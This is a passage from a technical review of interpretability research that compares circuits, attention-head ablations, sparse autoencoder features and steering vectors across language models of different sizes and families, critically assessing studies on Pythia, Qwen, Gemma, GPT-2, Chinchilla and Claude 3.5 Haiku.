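Overlap couldn't distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred only one way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on that item but only 27% on the eighth. One-way failures don't prove that the mechanisms differ, since one circuit may be less complete. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. Because the prompts affect which circuit is found, comparing two models requires the same mix of prompts for both.

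### A standard for comparing two models

These results suggest extracting the circuit several times from each model, measuring how much it varies within each model, and testing whether the circuits compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across 100 resamples is above 0.8. None of the Pythia models reached that level on the copying task, even though their circuits transferred well. Low overlap alone is therefore not a reason to reject a circuit.

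In a hypothetical example, a researcher extracts three circuits from a 16-bit model and three from its 4-bit copy. Pairs of circuits overlap by an average of 0.48 within the 16-bit model, 0.46 within the copy and 0.45 between the two, so quantization changed the circuits little more than repeating the search did. The two models have the same edges, so the researcher can also run each circuit in both models.

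| Invented accuracies | Run in the 16-bit model | Run in the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits from the 16-bit model | 91% | 85% |
| Circuits from the 4-bit copy | 90% | 86% |

Within each column, the circuits score about the same. The 4-bit copy is less accurate, but it doesn't seem to need different edges. If the 16-bit circuits had scored 40% in the copy, the copy would probably depend on edges that the original doesn't need.

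Models of different sizes have no matching edges, so researchers can only compare the roles of their components. Repeating the circuit search helps here too. For example, running it again on Pythia-160M would help show whether duplicate token heads are missing from the model or only from one extracted circuit.

### Comparing models without matching their parts

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how accurately a linear map can turn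 one set of activations into the other, so the models can have different widths.

If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the variant of the same model is closer, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

If you can't tell from the activations which model a variant came from, $p$ is about 0.5 and the score is close to 1. Sun and Toneva call such models congruent. If variants of the same model are always closer, $p$ is 1 and the score is 0.

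Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the two based on counting, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

On the names task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models from about 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could interpret Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B on this task.

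The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Models in one family share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Pythia-160M also scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and these exceptions are unexplained. The method uses each model's circuit to decide which components to alter, so an unreliable circuit could distort the score. Scoring two models from the same family that are known to use different algorithms would help show whether congruity reflects a shared algorithm or just a shared family.

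## Circuits across model families and attention designs

Differences in architecture, training data or training recipe could explain why Sun and Toneva's scores were so low between model families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the way attention heads share keys and values affects circuits more than model size does. However, the study counts heads differently in the two families it compares and includes no test on unrelated text, which weakens its evidence.

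### How heads share keys and values

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get the attention weights, then uses those weights to add up the values. In multi-head attention, the original design, each of a layer's $h$ heads has its own queries $Q_i$, keys $K_i$ and values $V_i$. The output of head $i$ is

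$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key.

While it generates text, a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this by giving several query heads the same keys and values. If a layer has $n$ key-value heads, each one serves $r = h/n$ query heads, and the output becomes

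$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is $i/r$ rounded down. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1.

A researcher can still remove one query head at a time. The layer multiplies each head's output $O_i$ by its own block of weights and adds up the results. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that setting $O_i$ to zero removes only that head's term from the sum. But setting the values of key-value head 1 to zero removes the outputs of all six query heads that use it.

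Two studies can also disagree about which heads matter only because their code ablates them at different points. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that zeroed a head's slice of the layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects this code measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

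### Head counts in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were the names task about John and Mary, an induction task on random tokens, and completing facts with one-token answers. Venkatesh ranked the heads, removed them one after another and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance. For the fact task, the table lists one count for facts that every tested model in the family completed correctly and another for all facts that the particular model completed correctly.

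| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the whole family knew | Facts this model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task even with all its heads, so its count for that task means little. Otherwise, the Qwen circuits seem far more concentrated at every size.

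However, removing one head in a Qwen model seems to remove a whole key-value head. Venkatesh describes the ablation this way, and the head rankings are consistent with it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five heads for the names task are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which all use the same key-value head. The top five also share a key-value head in the other two Qwen models, where each key-value head serves seven query heads. If so, removing "one head" in Qwen removes six or seven query heads, more than the two to five heads needed in Pythia.

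Dividing each count by the number of removable heads, which in Qwen means key-value heads, gives a fairer comparison. The Qwen figures for induction are upper limits, because some removals may have targeted query heads whose key-value head had already been removed.

| Model | Removable heads | Names | Induction | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 3.5% | – | 94% |
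| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 13% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 1.8% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

By this measure, the two larger Pythia models have more concentrated circuits for the names task than any of the Qwen models, and Qwen has no clear advantage on induction. The gap is still large only for factual recall.

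That gap depends on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals for the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 for all 357 facts that it knew, including those 84. Venkatesh suggests that Pythia uses more diffuse circuits for easy facts. Alternatively, the ranking may have been poor. That would explain why 94% of Pythia-160M's heads had to be removed, if heads that back each other up seemed unimportant when tested one at a time. The prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions.

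### One bottleneck for two tasks

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important heads for both tracking names and recalling facts are in the first layer, and in each model they use the same key-value head for both tasks. Removing it reduced factual recall accuracy to 1.7% in the 1.5B model and 4.8% in the 7B model. (Venkatesh attributes these figures to removing the single key-value head in the text, but to removing the whole first layer in the table.) Following a name through a sentence and recalling a capital city have little in common, so this key-value head may do basic processing that every task needs.

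Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out. For these, Venkatesh removed other heads or layers and measured the same tasks, finding little or no damage. This shows that the first layer is important, but not that it is important for these tasks in particular, because Venkatesh didn't measure how the removal affects unrelated text.

Other studies suggest that damage to the first layer often impairs a model generally. Xu removed all 16 first-layer heads from a model with 51 million parameters, and its loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 3.96. Removing four of them, a quarter of the layer, had little effect, but one key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B accounts for half of its layer's attention. In GPT-2 small, four of the five heads that Huang found most important for copying were in the first two layers. Removing these five harmed copying more than removing random heads did, but a larger rerun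 found no reliable evidence that the harm was specific to copying rather than shared with arithmetic.

The problem extends beyond early heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whole circuits of heads and MLP layers in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

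General damage to the model doesn't quite explain one result. Removing the key-value head from Qwen2.5-1.5B reversed its preference for the right name, moving the logit gap from 1.37 to −1.03. If the model could no longer process its input, the gap should be near zero, as it was in the 7B model (0.08). But a damaged model might still favor the wrong name because that name occurs twice. The simplest test for general damage would be to measure perplexity on ordinary text with the key-value head removed.

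Venkatesh also describes a "phase transition" in Qwen between 0.5B and 1.5B, where factual recall moves from layer 4 to the first layer and collapses to a single bottleneck. Venkatesh writes in the text that the 0.5B model needs eight removals, but the results table lists one. If the table is right, the location changed with size but the number of removals did not.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention design, so even a clear difference between the two families wouldn't show that grouped-query attention caused it. Testing that would require training matched models with and without grouping.

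### Three 1B models and their attention patterns

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the models from the earlier count of attention sinks. All three use standard multi-head attention, so grouping can't explain differences between them. For each of several attention patterns, Xu selected the heads that showed it most clearly, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for the names task in percentage points.

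| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Accuracy with all heads | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Removing random heads from the same layers, drawn ten times, usually had a much smaller effect. In OLMoE, for example, this lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, compared with 18 for removing the name movers. Xu doesn't report this control for Pythia's previous-token heads, which had the largest effect in the table. However, removing them didn't harm Pythia on the greater-than task, so they aren't essential for every task.

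In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name, left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads of this kind therefore matter in all three models, although their effect in OLMoE is not visible in accuracy alone.

Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small may explain why removing Pythia's name movers did not hurt its performance. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads from Pythia together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model became more likely to predict the wrong name than the right one. Tigges and colleagues also found name movers in Pythia's circuits. Removing one type of head at a time can therefore exaggerate the differences between models.

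The models also differed on three other tasks. In one, they continued a series such as the days of the week. In another, the prompt stated where two people lived, and the model had to name one person's city. The table shows the heads whose removal lowered accuracy most, and by how many percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year (−69) | Almost no loss of accuracy | Previous-token (−6) |
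| Next in series | Heads selected for attending to the current item (−38) | Heads selected for attending to the current item (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Who lives where | Mostly induction (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

The OLMo result on series is weak evidence because all five heads were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered the score by 58 points on average.

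Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models of this size rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. The evidence comes from a single such model, and on the greater-than task its previous-token heads were only slightly more important than the heads attending to the start year (6.0 points against 4.6).

Simpler mechanisms seem to carry over better. In a companion paper, Xu found three or four strong induction heads in each of the three models, and removing them nearly eliminated correct copying in a test. But the models copied the right token only 1–5% of the time before the removal, so the test could detect only a small loss. The test was also erratic. Removing one random set of heads from Pythia raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. The evidence from real text is better for OLMoE, where removing its four induction heads harmed repetition of earlier text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads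 did.

Two of Xu's other results suggest caution about attributing these differences to architecture:

- Xu tested a 124M model with GPT-2 small's architecture, apparently one trained on newer web text. It preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% for OpenAI's GPT-2 small in the original study of the names circuit. The prompts weren't identical, but training may well decide whether a model of this size can do the task.
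- Xu also trained a 51M model six times with different random seeds, and the heads that retrieved a code word from the prompt differed each time. In one run, four first-layer heads did most of the work, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left accuracy at 94%. In another, removing just four heads from the last two layers halved accuracy.

Each 1B model comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

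### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

If grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, they should be concentrated in every family that uses it. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six such models in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, though not to test this idea. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched the output of one head at a time from the "yes" run into the "no" run. A score of 1 means the head fully restored the logit gap between the answers, and 0 means it had no effect.

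| Model | Layer of top head | Top head's score | Second head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the four Qwen models share a localized circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components. The scores support the claim about Gemma but not the one about Llama. Llama's top head scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's and stands out more from the second-highest head.

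The better evidence for a difference comes from plotting the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" overlapped before the layer of the top head and separated after it, so this layer seems to write the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts had begun to separate several layers earlier, so their top heads probably pass on an existing signal. Two directions can miss a weak signal, so training a linear probe at each layer would better test whether the answer was already present in Qwen before that layer.

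Within Qwen, the top head is always 61–67% of the way through the model, but the connections between heads vary more. In the two smallest models, an earlier head clearly influences both top heads, with effects of 0.10 to 0.25. The strongest connections in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B have effects of only 0.06 and 0.02, and the paths reported for Qwen3-4B run through a neighbor of its top head instead of the head itself.

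Llama and Gemma were also the largest models in the study and the only ones described as instruction-tuned, so size or instruction tuning could also explain the difference. Still, all six models use grouped-query attention, and in at least Gemma the circuit isn't concentrated in one or two heads. This counts against Venkatesh's claim that attention design largely determines how concentrated a circuit is.

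### Multiple choice in a 70B model

The models in these comparisons have at most 9 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) was an early test on a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time on MMLU, while the 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so a researcher couldn't have found this circuit in the smaller model.

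Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component's output directly raised the correct letter's logit. 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 components from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. So a few components can dominate the final step even in a 70B model with standard multi-head attention, although the researchers only partly traced the earlier steps.

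The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Earlier heads seem to determine which letter they attend to by carrying information from the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list.

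When A, B, C and D were replaced with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss that they should have. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model did poorly, and these heads didn't seem to contribute. The heads' representation of list position is therefore partly tied to the usual letters. The standard methods worked well for locating components in a large model, but less well for explaining what those components compute on unfamiliar prompts.

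### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

More recent work at Anthropic traces features instead of whole heads and layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. They then graphed how features influenced each other and the model's output on one prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer model before applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then an Anthropic production model.

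*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts a line, and it then writes a line that leads to one of them. The proportion of its features that are shared between languages is also more than twice that of a smaller model. The same type of representation can therefore exist at both sizes but play a much larger role in the bigger model.

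These graphs can't settle the disagreements about attention heads. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed at their values on the given prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains for a version of the method. Fixing them makes the influence between features linear, so the contributions to each feature add up exactly, but the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token and not another. A graph from Claude and a list of name movers from Pythia therefore describe different parts of the computation. Anthropic also hasn't released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or parameter count, so outside researchers can't run the head-removal tests on it or include it in a comparison by size.

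## Moving features from small models to large ones

Running two models of different sizes on the same text gives a pair of activations for every token, even though their attention heads have no natural pairing. A researcher can fit a linear map between these activations and use it to transfer an SAE, a probe or a steering vector from one model to the other. Copying an SAE to a compressed model needs no map. Within a model family, mapped probes and steering vectors often work in the larger model, while mapped SAEs need further training. Even a good map is limited evidence that two models work the same way.

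### Fitting a map between two residual streams

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps for three pairs of models. Let $h_A$ be the residual stream of the smaller model at one layer, and $h_B$ that of the larger model at the same token. The method, called model stitching, fits one map up and one map down:

$$h_B \approx M_\uparrow h_A + c_\uparrow, \qquad h_A \approx M_\downarrow h_B + c_\downarrow$$

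Training minimises the squared error of both maps on web text, plus a penalty when mapping a vector to the other model and back doesn't return the original. For each small model's layer, Chen and colleagues chose the larger model's layer with the most strongly correlated activations.

Each map was tested by running one model up to the chosen layer, mapping its activations, and running the other model's remaining layers on the result. The table shows the resulting loss on ordinary text.

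| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model first, large model last | Large model first, small model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues call these results close to the original models' performance. That is fair for GPT-2, where the combination that starts in the small model predicts text about as well as the small model alone. But the Gemma combination that starts in the 2B model predicts text much worse than either model alone. Its loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so its perplexity is 2.5 times as high.

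Mapping the small model's activations into the larger model's residual stream and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence that the two models are similar, because that stream is wider, and almost any linear map into a wider space can be undone.

### Mapping an SAE, a probe or a steering vector

To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, one can map an activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. The maps are linear apart from their offsets, so these three steps amount to a single new SAE. If feature $i$ has encoder direction $w_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and the SAE's output bias is $b$, the new SAE has

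$$w_i' = M_\downarrow^{\top} w_i, \quad b_i' = b_i + w_i \cdot c_\downarrow, \quad d_i' = M_\uparrow d_i, \quad b' = M_\uparrow b + c_\uparrow$$

The encoder uses the downward map because it reads activations, and the decoder uses the upward map because it writes them. A probe $w$ also reads activations, so it becomes $M_\downarrow^{\top} w$, while a steering vector $v$ is added to them, so it becomes $M_\uparrow v$. The steering vector needs no offset because it is a difference between activations.

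Suppose each model's activations consist of two numbers, which match across the models except that the first is ten times as large in the larger model. A steering vector (1, 1) must then become (10, 1) to have the same effect, but a probe (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same score. Converting either one by the other's rule would distort it.

The next table shows how well the mapped SAEs worked without further training. The loss columns show how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

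| Pair | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, large model | Rise in loss, small model | Rise in loss, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the problem is the difference in width. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, but an SAE from the 2B model can only represent a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, however good the map is.

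### Cheaper SAE training

The mapped SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, starting from either random weights or the mapped SAE. Those that started from the mapped SAE needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even counting the computation used for the map.

This saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. By their estimates, a full training run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for Pythia-70M and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for Pythia-160M, while fitting the map takes about 1% as many as the larger run. A researcher who wants both SAEs could save up to about 30% of the total compute. Someone who wants only the larger model's SAE would use more compute by training the small one first.

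The advantage also seems to shrink with longer training. In the fitted curves, reconstruction error fell more slowly with compute from the mapped initialization than from a random one (exponents of 0.14 versus 0.16 in Pythia and 0.10 versus 0.15 in GPT-2).

Features that started at the mapped directions also stayed closer to their starting points than features that started at random ones. An SAE initialized with the mapped directions is therefore biased toward the small model's features and would be a poor tool for checking whether the larger model has different ones.

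### Which directions transfer

Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's residual stream was about as accurate on Pythia-160M, on average, as a probe trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features did better than probes on random features in most datasets, but transferred poorly for identifying programming and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same mapped features recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the information was still there in a slightly different form.

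Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in one of 20 other languages. For seven of these languages, the table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were in the target language. Without steering, the share was at most 1%.

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
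| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked 32% of the time and the transferred ones 22%. These averages make transfer look better than it was, because the model's own vectors failed for several languages, such as French, that should have been easy. In the 11 languages where the model's own vectors worked at least 15% of the time, they averaged 54% and the transferred vectors 18%.

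Greek transferred poorly, even though the 2B model's Greek vector worked 85% of the time in that model. Both models therefore have a direction that produces Greek, but the map between them doesn't connect the two directions. More common languages transferred better, probably because the map's training text was mostly English. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the larger model lacks a feature. A company that wants to transfer its detector for made-up citations should fit the map on text that contains many citations.

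Chen and colleagues also compared structural and semantic SAE features. They asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified features active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. To measure transfer, they correlated each feature's estimated effect on the next token in the two models.

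Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. But the difference could come from the map alone, because a map trained on squared error fits common patterns best and structural features are active more often.

A few features in GPT-2 small have a known function inside the model. Two write mostly to directions that have little direct effect on the logits, and they still did after being mapped to GPT-2 medium. Another makes a later head attend more to the first token, which largely switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, it still did this to one head but also had the opposite effect on another, making that head attend less to the first token.

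### What a good map proves

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains what stitching measures using the fact that a map can't create information. If the larger model can finish a task from the smaller model's mapped activations, the smaller model's activations must already contain the information the task needs. Testing the reverse requires a map from the larger model to the smaller one.

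A small model and a large one may represent the same information but use it differently. For example, both could represent that a name has occurred before, while only one uses this to decide who received a drink. A researcher could check by ablating the direction that represents this information in the small model and its mapped version in the large one, then comparing the effects on the models' answers.

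Stitching can succeed between networks with little in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. They also fed clustered random noise into the later layers of image classifiers. This presumably works because the classifier needs only a typical activation for each class, and a map can turn each cluster into one. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that such tests miss differences in what each model ignores.

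Chen and colleagues' maps have to meet a stricter requirement, because they must reproduce the other model's activations and not just its answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls this kind of matching a good compromise between comparing activations and comparing behavior. It can still miss whatever the larger model represents in its remaining dimensions.

### How much two SAEs agree on the same model

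Other studies train separate SAEs on two models and look for matching features. Interpreting the result requires knowing how well two SAEs trained on the same model match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one so that their directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

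Two SAEs of Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared only 42% of them. For two SAEs of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. About 35% of the features in a typical Pythia-160M SAE had no match in any of eight others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise.

These numbers set a rough limit on what a comparison between models can find. If SAEs trained on a small and a large model share 35% of their features, that overlap may be no lower than the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model. The limit depends on the SAE's size, type and training time, so each study needs its own estimate from repeated SAE training runs on one model.

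Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Features that don't reappear have little effect individually, but together they often span the same low-dimensional subspaces in each SAE. Comparing groups of features may therefore be more reliable than counting individual matches.

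### Matched features and universal neurons

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two models by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text, then measured the similarity between the two sets of decoder directions. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings.

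The gap is too large to be chance, but it applies only to the best-matched features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose features responded mainly to punctuation or had no top word in common, as well as pairs that shared a feature with another pair. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

The similarity expected by chance also varies a lot. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70M and 160M, similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a model's width and depth can distort such scores. It corrects for this by shuffling which activations are matched to the same input and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produces.

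Unrelated features can look related without the right baseline. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map from 16,384 decoder directions of Gemma-2-9B to the same number in Gemma-2-2B, without first matching the features. They took the remaining error, which had a Frobenius norm of 114, as strong evidence that the two sets are linearly related. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, the target directions had a norm of 128, so the map left 79% of the variance unexplained. A map of this size, with 3,584 inputs, would leave about 78% unexplained even if the directions were unrelated. The random matrices they used for comparison had a much larger error, but that may have been because their entries were larger.

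A newer approach trains one set of features for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs, and its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features from separate SAEs that were matched after training. However, the training itself encourages agreement between the models, and the four models were too similar in size to test whether sharing works across sizes.

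Individual neurons can also match across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) looks for "universal" neurons, whose activations are highly correlated across five separately trained GPT-2 models. Over 80% of those it found remained universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them clearly raised the loss. But the five models are the same size, so the study doesn't show whether larger models have these neurons too.

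### Steering models of up to 235 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues' steering results are better evidence than their comparison of decoders. A refusal vector from Gemma-2-2B changed Gemma-2-9B's responses to harmful requests about as much as the 9B model's own vector did, although each point on their curves averages only 15 samples. Their formula also adds the map's offset to the steering vector, but the offset should cancel, so part of the effect could come from a constant shift unrelated to refusal. They leave open whether a vector from a 100M model could steer a 70B one.

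Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested transfer between Qwen3 models that differ in size by more than a hundredfold. Vitenko started with 35 points in one reasoning trace of Qwen3-1.7B where the model was about to double-check its work. At each point, one network described the model's activation in words, Vitenko edited the description to say that the solution would continue, and another network turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The average difference between the two activations gave a direction that makes the model check its work less often.

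Vitenko mapped this direction into three larger models and added it between paragraphs of their reasoning. The table shows how many fewer tokens the models generated on 400 math questions. The last two columns are controls, one using a difference of means computed in the larger model and the other using a random direction mapped the same way.

| Model | Mapped direction | Model's own difference of means | Random direction, mapped |
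|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | 26.7% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | 25.9% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | Not tested | −3.5% (other questions) |

Random directions made the answers longer, so the map alone doesn't explain the shorter answers. Accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points in the larger models, but they already got about 98–99% of these questions right. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points.

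The savings are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model and, among the settings that preserved accuracy, chose the one whose savings on practice questions were closest to the 1.7B model's. The mapped direction outperformed the larger models' own difference of means, but that isn't evidence that transfer beats refitting, because the same kind of direction also outperformed difference of means in the 1.7B model. A fair comparison would be between the mapped direction and one built from scratch in a larger model using Vitenko's method.

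The 235B model had 8-bit weights, so the two models in this transfer differed in precision as well as size. The result is the best evidence so far that a direction from a very small model can work in a very large one, but it covers only one behavior in one model family.

Reading the larger models' activations was harder. Vitenko mapped them down to the 1.7B model, described them in words and reconstructed them. The reconstructions explained 33% of the variance for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model itself. The descriptions only weakly reflected differences between the small and large models in how likely they were to start a check, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. They mostly described the text that both models had read. An alarm carried over from a small model could likewise miss what is specific to the larger one.

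### Probes keep more of their performance than steering vectors

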